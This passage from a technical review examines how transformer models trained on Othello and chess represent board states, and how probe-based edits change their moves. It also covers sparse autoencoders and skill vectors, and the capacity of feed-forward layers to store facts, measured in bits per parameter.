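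The compression probably works because the squares are not independent. For example, every disc touches at least one other. Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary linear probe by keeping only its k strongest patterns (a truncated singular value decomposition). With k = 80, which needs as many parameters as their own probe, accuracy was 85%. Reaching 99% required k = 120. They see this as evidence for structure beyond low rank. However, the comparison somewhat favours their probe because it was trained under the 104-entry limit, while the ordinary probe was truncated only after training.

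This does not mean that Othello-GPT itself compresses the board into 104 dimensions. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network uses separate square and colour vectors. They did find that about 60% of a square embedding's nearest neighbours belong to squares that touch it on the board. Distance in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in the similarity between embeddings, compared with only 24% when they replaced the network's activations with random vectors for each square and state, on the same boards. Any overlap in the real network is therefore likely to be greatest between neighbouring squares, where a side effect is most likely to change which moves are legal.

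### Editing one square

Li and colleagues made the first board edits with their nonlinear probe. They used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe's output matched the new state of the chosen square. Nanda and colleagues instead added one probe vector at each layer. Both groups used 1,000 test cases per experiment and counted move errors in the same way.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
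|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc by gradient descent, board reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, board unreachable in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip or erase by adding a vector, second half of the game only | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "just flipped" vector from a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

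The network cannot have seen the unreachable boards in training, so it cannot have stored the right moves for them. To predict those moves, it must combine the states of individual squares, including the edited one, according to something close to the rules.

All these edits act on several layers, and a change at a single layer often doesn't last. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the colour of C4 at layer 5, but the probe read the original colour again at layer 6. The edit held after they repeated it at later layers. The original colour probably returned because attention in the next layer still reads from the earlier, unedited token positions, which describe the original game. Starting the edits too early disturbs layers where the board is still incomplete, while starting too late leaves too few layers to turn the new board into new moves. Li and colleagues got the best results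 by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers in a row.

Repeated edits also change the residual stream more than the strength α suggests. The stream carries every addition forward, and the probe directions are similar from layer to layer, so eight additions of strength 1 can push it almost eight times as far as one, with proportionally larger side effects. If the model still predicts the right moves after edits this large, either the overlaps that matter are small or the later layers tolerate a lot of interference.

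Nanda's first experiments give an idea of what editing one layer can achieve. He reversed the reading of a square after layer 4 and multiplied it by a scale he adjusted by hand. In most of the few games he tried, the predictions changed in the right direction, but newly legal moves tended to score lower than other legal moves. Ordinary legal moves in these games had a log probability of about −2, or 14%, and illegal ones about −11, which is practically zero. Raising a move from −11 to −4 is a large change, but the move's probability is still only 1.8%. Nanda offered these experiments as case studies and called them the weakest part of his investigation.

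### Editing several squares

If the directions for different squares don't interfere, an editor should be able to change several squares by adding several vectors. Nanda tried this once, flipping F5 and F6 together to make G6 illegal. It partly worked, but the effect was weaker and more fragile than with one square.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea systematically on 1,000 positions. They either added one ordinary probe vector for each square or edited the binding matrix. For the second method, they replace the square's old state in B with the new one:

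ΔB = rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

They then use the pseudo-inverse of M to find the smallest change to the stream that produces this change in B. This avoids one risk of editing along readout directions, because the edit moves the entries of B in the intended proportions and no others. Some spillover remains even so. The score for state c on another square j changes by an amount proportional to

(rⱼ · rₛ) × ((f_new − f_old) · f꜀)

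If the 64 squares are embedded as unit vectors in 52 dimensions, the argument behind the Welch bound implies that the average square's squared overlaps with the other squares add up to at least 64/52 − 1 = 0.23. The spillover is small, and neighbouring squares should receive most of it.

Both methods reduced the error count to nearly zero, including when they edited several squares at once. This is the best available evidence that edits to the Othello board can be combined, but two details of the test make it weaker than it looks.

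For each test position, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for each edited square, which gives 100 combinations for two squares and 1,000 for three. They don't explain how they picked the combination behind each reported score. If they took the one with the fewest errors, the result shows only that a working combination exists for almost every position, not that an editor could find it without knowing the answer. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a strong reading needs a larger push than a weak one. But an editor can set the strength from the reading itself, before looking at the predicted moves, and a test with such a rule would show whether the edits work without knowing the answer.

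They also counted a move as predicted if its probability exceeded 1%. This test is stricter than the earlier score in that it doesn't use the number of legal moves, but more lenient in that a newly legal move with a probability of 1.8% counts even if every other legal move has 14%. Nanda's imperfect edits could have passed it.

### Unintended changes to other squares

The move scores don't detect changes to the other 63 squares if the legal moves stay the same. Changing the owner of a single disc can leave the legal moves the same, and Lee and colleagues excluded such cases when they chose the squares to edit.

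Li and colleagues considered whether their edits might flip other squares. They added a penalty for changes to the probe's reading of those squares and tried nine weights for it. In this series, the average was 0.22 errors without the penalty. With it, the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with no clear pattern. The edits may have had few side effects to suppress, or some that the move score missed. Reading all 64 squares with a probe after each edit would distinguish these possibilities and take very little compute.

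Some indirect evidence suggests that edits are isolated, changing one square without disturbing others. Li and colleagues edited each square of a board in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the figures they show, it fell sharply when they edited the squares that make the move legal, and much less when they edited other squares. If edits to distant squares regularly disturbed the squares around them, some of those disturbances should have affected the top move's probability.

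These experiments also edit only the latest position and score only the next move. They don't show whether the altered board would persist after another move, when the network recomputes the board from the unaltered list of moves.

### Other features in the same layers

Besides the board state, the stream encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found directions for these flips, and a linear probe identifies the flipped discs with an F1 score of up to 97% (F1 combines the share of flagged discs that are correct with the share of flipped discs found). Subtracting such a direction removes about 70% of the errors without explicitly changing the mine and yours directions (last row of the table). A disc that the opponent has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so the flipped and yours directions may overlap, or later layers may use both. In either case, the network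 represents who owns a freshly flipped disc in more than one way, and an ordinary board edit deliberately changes only one of them.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the stream after layer 5 also contains linear information about whether a move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks. The directions for legal and illegal moves are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83.

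The board takes 124 directions. Adding 64 for flipped discs, 60 for the latest move and 60 for the legality of each next move brings the total to 308, still well below the stream's 512 dimensions. But this total includes only features that researchers thought to look for, and each feed-forward layer has 2,048 neurons that write to the same stream. Nanda called 128 dimensions a major investment for the network but thought it was probably using superposition anyway. The figure of 0.25 features per dimension is therefore a minimum for Othello-GPT as a whole.

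The network may also use features that represent several squares at once. *Dictionary learning* breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this method to identify a feature in an early layer of an Othello model that represents the states of six squares together. It also finds many features with nearly the same meaning. Nanda had attributed such redundancy to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backup features, but this model was trained without dropout.

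### Many small rules around one board

Othello-GPT seems to track the board with many local rules, rather than updating it move by move as an ordinary program would. It has only eight layers, and each layer processes all the moves at once, so it cannot make 60 updates in sequence for a 60-move game. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite an earlier discovery of a neuron in an early layer that follows one such rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is often right, but the disc on A4 may have flipped a different line, and other rules then have to correct the error.

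Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict how strongly it responds, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in the response of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square next to an opposing disc with one of the player's own discs behind it.

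Next they switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It dropped below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases in the first group and 1.5% in the second, evidently because other neurons support the same predictions.

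This redundancy is less of a problem when editing the board state than when editing neurons. Switching off neurons requires finding every one that supports a move. Changing the square's state affects all the neurons that read the square, including those that nobody has identified. These neurons also respond to combinations of squares, and a small shift in one reading often won't change their response. This should filter out some of the interference.

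A second complete copy of the board would make edits harder, because later layers could still use the unedited copy. To look for one, Singh and colleagues removed the two probe directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique. But 33% is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would be right for about half the squares in an ordinary set of games, and a trained probe should do better by using the states of neighbouring squares. The new probe may have trained badly, or the test may have weighted the three states equally. The result is consistent with a single linear copy in that layer, but the experiment needs to be repeated. It also doesn't rule out nonlinear copies or the information at earlier token positions that can undo an edit.

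### Moves before the board

From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, although they had expected the network to complete the board first and then derive the moves from it. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may use a simpler rule, such as checking for an empty square surrounded by discs. The probes also become less accurate towards the end, and Cao and colleagues found that the total probability of illegal moves rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

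Late-game predictions can thus partly bypass the board, which weakens the idea that everything passes through one board. But this shortcut has little effect on whether editing the board changes the moves, since edits in this phase still lower the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The later layers apparently use the board to revise the early guesses strongly enough to override them.

The training data may be a more serious limitation. The edit scores come from models trained on millions of random games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 140,000 games by expert players, less than a hundredth as many. Its top move was illegal in 5.17% of positions, and even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of its squares. Cao and colleagues cite research in which a model trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. In Li and colleagues'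 figures, edits all over the board affect the expert model's top move, as one would expect if it has learned some strategy. If its predictions change after an edit to a distant square, the change could therefore be a side effect or a sensible response to a different position, and the rules of Othello can't be used to distinguish the two.

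## Chess models: more square states than dimensions

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 states. Karvonen's linear probes have a readout direction for each state of each of the 64 squares, or 832 in all. As in Othello, adding the same number to all of a square's scores doesn't change the probe's prediction, so 12 directions per square are enough, or 768 in all. The model has only 512 dimensions, so some of these 768 directions must be weighted sums of others.

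Chess models are thus more crowded than Othello models but less crowded than language models, and their board edits score lower than Othello's. Crowding would predict the lower scores, but the count of 768 is less informative than it looks, and the experiments on the two games differ in several other ways.

### From readouts to features

The count comes from the probe and doesn't show how many dimensions the network uses for the board. Pawns can't stand on the first or last row, which rules out 32 combinations of piece and square. Each side always has exactly one king, so two more readings follow from the rest. That leaves 734, still well above 512 dimensions. The remaining combinations are strongly correlated in human games. For example, Karvonen's probe readings strongly indicate that the black king is not on White's side of the board. A network can use fewer dimensions for arrangements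 that rarely arise and lose little accuracy.

The model can save more dimensions by representing a piece's type and colour separately. In the non-peer-reviewed preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained three probes on a chess model of width 768: one for type, one for colour and one for both together. Each vector in the joint probe was close to the sum of a type vector and a colour vector. If this held exactly, a square would need only seven directions: one for occupied or empty, five for the differences between the six types, and one for colour. The whole board would then need at most 448 directions, which fit into 512 dimensions. The vectors for "white pawn on C4" and "white knight on C4" would still overlap, but vectors for different squares would not have to.

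The sum is an approximation, and nobody has shown that Karvonen's narrower models store the board this way. But the example shows that accurate readouts for 768 combinations are possible without interference between squares. In principle, a linear probe could tell 13 states apart with only two dimensions per square if the network arranged the states around a circle, although the margins between neighbouring states would be small.

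A probe may also read out something that the network does not use. In their survey, Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. Stronger claims require an edit and a measured change in behaviour. The count may also be too low, because the stream has to carry more than the states of the squares. Karvonen's models also have to track castling rights and possible en passant captures. Because they read chess notation one character at a time, they have to track their place within a half-written move as well.

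### Deleting a piece

Karvonen turned to chess because earlier edits had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games. He suspected that the model had been trained on too few games, so he trained his chess models on about 120 times as many, using 16 million games from Lichess, a public chess site. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the 8-layer model 99.6%.

He trained the probes on 10,000 further games and tested them on another 10,000. The probes correctly identified the state of 99.6% of squares in the larger model, or about one error every four boards, and 99.1% in the smaller one, or about one error every two boards. Similar probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, largely because so many squares are empty or easy to guess.

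For the deletion test on 5,000 positions, Karvonen edited five layers of the larger model and four of the smaller one. The smaller model's legal-move rate on the altered board rose from 41.0% to 90.4%, close to the larger model's 92.0%. The scores without an edit are well above zero because the models give some probability to moves by other pieces.

After Karvonen's edit deleted a piece, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% were legal on the original. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore ones that the deleted piece had been blocking. An edit could in principle score well by only stopping the model from moving the deleted piece, without making it treat the square as empty, but that can't fully explain these results.

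In Karvonen's pictures, the other pawns became less distinct after he deleted the one on C2. Crowding is one possible cause. Another is that the vectors for "my pawn" on different squares share a component, since one side's pawns tend to stand on their home squares together. Subtracting one vector would then weaken the reading for every pawn, even in a layer with more than enough dimensions. Checking all the other pieces could help distinguish these causes, because a shared pawn component should mainly affect pawns. Karvonen gives only this one example and does not measure the side effect over the 5,000 positions.

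How well an edit works depends heavily on the layer. When he edited only one layer of the smaller model, the success rate was 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last, compared with 41.0% without an edit. Davis and colleagues likewise found that edits work best between layers 3 and 7 of their 12-layer model, although the probe is most accurate at layers 7 and 8. They think late edits fail because the network has already used the board by then.

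This also helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Karvonen's. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and compared two gradients at the final layer. One is the direction that most affects a board probe's error, and the other is the direction that most affects the next-move prediction error. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every model, so Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board state read by the probe has little or no causal role in most of them. But Karvonen's edits also have almost no effect at the final layer, so both findings would fit a network that uses the board state in its middle layers.

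### Player skill in the same activations

A model that predicts human chess moves benefits from estimating how strong the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model.

He then computed a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector at every position in the input should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess engine, adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. Adding it helped far more in games that began with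 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen attributes this to the model predicting weaker moves after random ones, because random moves resemble the play of weak players. Consistent with this, his probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

The skill vector changes which legal move the model prefers, so a clean skill edit should not change the model's representation of the board. Karvonen used only edit strengths at which more than 98% of moves stayed legal, and found that much stronger edits produced illegal moves and random characters. So skill and board state can be changed separately within some range, but he didn't use a probe to read the board state before and after the skill edit.

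In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) made a similar check on Maia-2, a model that takes the board and the players' ratings and predicts the move a human of that rating would make. They chose positions where the model blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Amplifying internal features related to these concepts raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while the probes' readings barely changed. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Maia-2 doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, so this result may not carry over to Karvonen's models. Still, it shows that a large change in play need not degrade the network's representation of the position.

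### How strong an edit should be

An edit must be strong enough to remove the piece without disturbing everything else. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) looked for the best strength at each point in a game. They used a 12-layer chess model and set the length of the added vector to η times the length of the normalised stream. For 500 games, they deleted the piece that the model was about to move and tried values of η from 0 to 2. They measured the legal move probability mass, which is the total probability on next tokens that can form part of a legal move on the altered board.

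The best strength at move x was close to

η = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

which gives about 0.56 at move 1, 0.33 at move 3 and 0.30 from move 5 onwards. The strength therefore has to shrink with the length of the input, but almost all of the change happens in the opening. After the first move, a suitable value such as 0.3 put 92% of the probability on legal tokens. The range of values that work also becomes narrower as the game goes on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each further token contributes proportionally less to the stream, and that a strong edit may overwrite the finer information that builds up later. They offer both as hypotheses.

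The 2026 preprint reports the same measure for 498,058 edits at a fixed strength of 0.5. Tokens that were legal on the altered board received 41.0% of the probability without an edit and 88.8% with one. Some of the remaining 11.2% may be due to edits that were too strong, since a strength of about 0.3 worked best for most of the game in the earlier experiments.

Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% when they added the probe vector. This matters for crowding because a random vector overlaps slightly with a very large number of readouts. The later layers evidently tolerate many small disturbances, so harmful side effects probably come from a few larger overlaps with related features.

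Karvonen's own search suggests that the best strength varies from position to position. When he tried a range of strengths for each move and looked for one that gave legal moves, he succeeded about 98% of the time. He calls this an upper bound because the search relies on knowing which moves are legal, and trying many strengths also makes a chance success more likely. He then tried a rule that doesn't need that knowledge, which sets the strength so that the probe's score for the piece falls to a fixed target. This did 1–2% worse than using one strength throughout, so the probe's score isn't enough to work out the strength a position needs.

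### Finding board features without labels

Dictionary learning is another way to estimate how many separate board features a network has, and unlike probing, it doesn't require someone to name the features in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the residual stream into several thousand numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the stream from them.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game on activations after the sixth layer of Othello-GPT and the 8-layer chess model. They scored the autoencoders in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best identifies each square state and averaged these features' F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they kept every feature that is right about some square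 state at least 95% of the time when active, then rebuilt the board from the kept features that were active.

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, best autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Coverage, linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, best autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction, linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.01 | 0.08 |

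Their appendix lists lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference, so the size of the gap between the games is uncertain. The autoencoders recover most of the board, but seldom with one feature per square state. Many features instead represent arrangements of pieces, such as a white pawn on E4 and a white knight on F3. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* mentions an earlier Othello search for accurate single-square features, which found them for only 33 of the 192 square states.

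The autoencoder's training objective is a better explanation than crowding. It penalises active features, which favours using one feature for several pieces over one for each. The autoencoders that Davis and colleagues trained on their own chess model had about 14 active features on average, while a chess position can contain 32 pieces. Crowding is unlikely to be the main reason because chess has six times as many square states per dimension as Othello, yet coverage is almost the same.

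Features that combine several squares work poorly for editing just one of them. When Davis and colleagues derived their edit vectors from the autoencoders, legal tokens received about 41% of the probability, almost the same as with no edit. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), however, finds that autoencoders capture compositional features in Othello more robustly than linear probes do. Both findings can be right, because a feature for a whole arrangement of pieces may describe a position well even if an editor can't use it to remove one pawn.

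None of these scores measures how many features the network itself has. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one feature into several, and that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The control in the table randomised the game-playing network rather than the autoencoder's directions, so it doesn't address this problem.

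### Possible reasons for the lower scores

Adding a vector removed 96% of the move errors in the standard Othello test, while Karvonen's edit removed 87% of the illegal moves in his larger model. At least four things other than crowding could explain the difference.

The tests differ in other ways besides the leniency of the Othello score. Karvonen's test is harder in one respect, because a chess move in his models takes several characters and a mistake in any of them can make the move illegal. But it is also easier, because he samples five moves and so can't tell whether the model has overlooked a legal one, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the Othello model's predictions with the complete set of legal moves. Davis and colleagues score one token at a time. A token is usually one square, so a prediction can count as legal before the model has chosen where the piece will go.

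Edit strength could explain most of the gap. Karvonen reached 98% by searching for a strength in each position, which corresponds to removing about 97% of the illegal moves, as good as the Othello result. This figure is optimistic, but it means that a vector along the probe direction can usually produce legal play if the editor finds the right length.

Deleting a piece also creates an unfamiliar position. Othello edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes as a stringent test. But that network had learned from random games, where strange positions are common. Balogh and Jelasity tested an unedited chess model trained on the same 16 million human games that Karvonen used. They had an opponent choose legal moves that were likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in about 39% of games that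 started from openings in the training data, and in 86% of those that started with 30 random moves by each player. One missing piece is a much smaller departure from normal play, but some of the errors after a deletion could come from the unfamiliar position rather than the edit. Researchers could estimate how many by constructing legal games that lead to the altered boards and testing the unedited model on them.

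Rare combinations of piece and square may be especially hard to edit. Davis and colleagues found that deleting a black queen from the first row gave the worst results, and deleting one from A1 was a notable failure. They suspect the cause is pawn promotions, which happen on that row and which the model had trouble predicting because they are rare in its training data.

The remaining difference is the human games, since a model that has learned strategy may respond to a lost piece differently from a model of random games. But it's unclear whether random games would help. With ordinary next-move training, Balogh and Jelasity's model of 10 million random games failed against the same kind of opponent 97% of the time, although play started from random openings instead of human ones. They didn't edit the board state in either model.

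No study has isolated the effect of crowding in chess models. Karvonen's two models have the same width, so the difference between 90.4% and 92.0% is not evidence about crowding. The model of Davis and colleagues is 50% wider, with one free readout per dimension instead of 1.5. Its edits score no better, but its training data, notation and scoring also differ. A direct test would be to train chess models of several widths on the same games with the same number of layers, set the edit strength by a fixed rule, and read all 64 squares after each deletion. If crowding causes the side effects, the other squares should change less in wider models.

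## How large language models store facts

A chess model computes where the pieces stand as it processes a game, and the result exists only in the activations of that run. A language model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French" must have the answer stored in its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The number of board features that fit into a layer is therefore a poor guide to the number of facts a model can store.

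### Feed-forward layers as associative memory

The usual account treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored vector when it receives a matching input. Recall then takes four steps:

1. By the last token of the subject's name, attention has gathered the parts of the name into the residual stream.
2. The layer's first matrix and its nonlinear function turn the stream into a hidden vector, the key.
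3. The second matrix, W, maps the key to the value, which the layer adds to the stream.
4. Later layers pick out the property that the prompt asks for, and the final matrix turns it into a high score for "French".

Meng and colleagues based this account on an experiment in which they garbled the subject's name, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the name.

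A small example shows how one matrix can hold several facts. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is k₁ = (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is k₂ = (0, 1). The values are vectors for Paris and Rome, perpendicular and of length 1. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

W = v(Paris) k₁ᵀ + v(Rome) k₂ᵀ

Each term multiplies its value by the inner product of its key with the input. When the input is k₁, the two inner products are 1 and 0, so the output is exactly the vector for Paris. An editor can replace Paris with any other city without changing the answer for the Colosseum.

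Now add the Space Needle, with the key k₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Even before anyone stores a city for it, the matrix returns 0.6 times Paris plus 0.8 times Rome. The outputs for k₁ and k₂ determine the output for every vector in the plane, so no matrix can return exactly Seattle for k₃ and still return exactly the right vectors for the other two. Adding a third term, v(Seattle) k₃ᵀ, gives these scores, with the vector for Seattle perpendicular to the others:

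| Input | Paris | Rome | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Space Needle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The correct answer has the highest score in every row, so the memory gives three correct answers from two-dimensional keys, although none of its outputs is exact. But for the Colosseum, Rome leads by only 0.2. If the Colosseum's key is rotated slightly to (0.4, 0.92), Rome scores 0.92 and Seattle 0.98, so the memory gives the wrong answer.

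Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, call this lead the margin. They inserted trained fact-storing layers into a small transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens. The layer alone gave every right answer as soon as the smallest margin was above zero. The whole transformer became accurate only when the smallest margin was well above zero, because attention gives the layer imperfect keys. The possible error in the key grew with the number of irrelevant tokens.

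Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a sum of this kind over a set of example inputs, after a correction for correlations between the keys. The memory account is therefore a valid description of the layer, but the theorem isn't evidence that the layer stores facts, because it applies equally to a layer in Othello-GPT or one with random weights.

### Stored facts and current states

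Every square on the board has a value on every input, so the game model must represent all 64 at once, and they take up room in the residual stream at every move. A fact in a language model, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, is not needed for most inputs. The weights that store it take part in every run, but they contribute the fact only when the input produces a key close to the one for Darrieux.

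The width of the stream therefore limits how much of a current state a model can represent, because the active features have to share the stream's m dimensions. An Othello position contains at most about 99 bits of information, since 60 squares have three possible states and the four centre squares have two. For stored facts, the limit is the number of parameters. Adding layers gives a model more weights for storing facts without widening the stream, and most stored facts never appear in the stream together.

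Facts can also share values. A network can use one direction for "French" to represent the mother tongue of a million native speakers, as long as it can tell their keys apart from those of other people. It can use the same direction for a sentence about French grammar.

Othello-GPT and large language models both hold dormant associations and track current states. In Othello-GPT, for example, one neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" after a move on A4. A language model can track which character in a story is holding the key. A board edit changes a current state, whereas a fact edit changes long-term memory. Changing one of Othello's rules in the weights would be a closer match for a fact edit.

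### How many associations a layer can hold

If every output had to be exact, a matrix could store at most as many unrelated associations as its keys have dimensions. Requiring only that the right answer get the highest score raises the limit enormously. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the limit for a square matrix with m rows and m columns that links n random keys to n different random values. In very large matrices, storage is possible up to

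n ln n = m²/2

The scale of this limit follows from a counting argument. A random matrix gives one input the right answer with probability 1/n. If the inputs were independent, it would get all n right with probability 1/nⁿ, which is e to the power of −n ln n. Adjusting the m² entries can overcome these odds only while n ln n is at most a fixed multiple of m². Finding the exact multiple is much harder. Giorlandino and colleagues first derived it with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of wrong answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues then proved the same threshold for the original problem in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026).

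With m = 4,096, the formula gives about 628,000 associations, or 153 per dimension. The simple sum in the landmark example, known as the Hebbian rule, reaches a quarter of the limit on n ln n, which allows about 174,000 associations. These figures are rough because the formula becomes accurate very slowly as matrices grow, and the networks that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more than it predicts.

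The best matrices outperform the Hebbian rule by distributing the margins more evenly. Under the Hebbian rule, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some associations have a large lead while others fail. A matrix near the limit raises the score of every right answer just above that of its strongest competitor. This uses the weights efficiently, but it also means a nearly full memory has little margin to absorb an imperfect key or a side effect from an edit.

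Real feed-forward layers have a nonlinear function between their two matrices, and their keys are not random. For a layer with h hidden neurons and F facts, Garcia and colleagues construct weights whose smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(F ln F / (m h))

where C is a constant and the keys and values point in random directions. The product m × h is proportional to the number of parameters, so the layer needs a number of parameters proportional to F ln F. No method can do better than this growth rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits per fact. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, from 2025, had already matched this minimum for values that are far enough apart.

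When keys cluster, the subtracted term grows. Garcia and colleagues multiply it by three penalties: one for overlapping keys, one for overlapping values, and one for facts with similar keys that also have easily confused answers. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of the product of these penalties. In their experiments, the formulas closely predict the margins of the constructed layers. The theory covers a single layer with constructed weights. Layers trained by gradient descent store the same facts with a sixth to a tenth of the parameters that the best construction uses.

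A layer can store facts with much less sharing of neurons, but it needs many more of them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a layer that reserves three hidden neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 possible answers, that layer would need 3 million neurons, compared with 2,048 per layer in Othello-GPT.

### Measurements in bits per parameter

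Researchers need data with a precisely known information content to measure how much trained models can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and drew their birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers at random. Each person's biography contains about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million of these biographies in varied wording, and calculated the stored bits from the probabilities the models assigned to the names and attributes. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

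This figure measures usable knowledge, since the models could also answer questions about the people after some fine-tuning. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The composition of the training text had a larger effect. When seven-eighths of the tokens were useless for the test, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A model trained on the open web may therefore store far less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

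They also found that removing every feed-forward layer left the capacity per parameter unchanged when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5 when each fact appeared 100 times. This complicates the account of feed-forward layers as memories, because attention layers can evidently store facts too. The result doesn't show that they do so when feed-forward layers are available, but an edit to a feed-forward matrix may leave part of the stored information unchanged.

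Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence contains 704 bits. They measured how much of a sequence a model had stored by counting the bits saved when they used the model's predictions to compress it. As the dataset grew, the stored total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and widths of up to 512. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The estimate is a lower bound, because training doesn't always find the best weights.

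| Study | Material | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 1 million to 500 million | 2 |
| The same | Each fact seen 100 times | 1 million to 500 million | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |

Reciting a string is a different task from giving a person's birth date when asked, so the higher figure doesn't mean that newer models hold more facts per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the storage capacity of the small matrices that developers often add to a finished model and train while its original weights stay fixed. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, these matrices stored at least 2.00 bits of random sequences per added parameter.

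The linear theory's limit of m²/2 works out to about 0.72 bits per parameter, which is below all of the measurements in the table. But the theory assumes fixed random keys, whereas training can move keys apart and use nonlinear layers.

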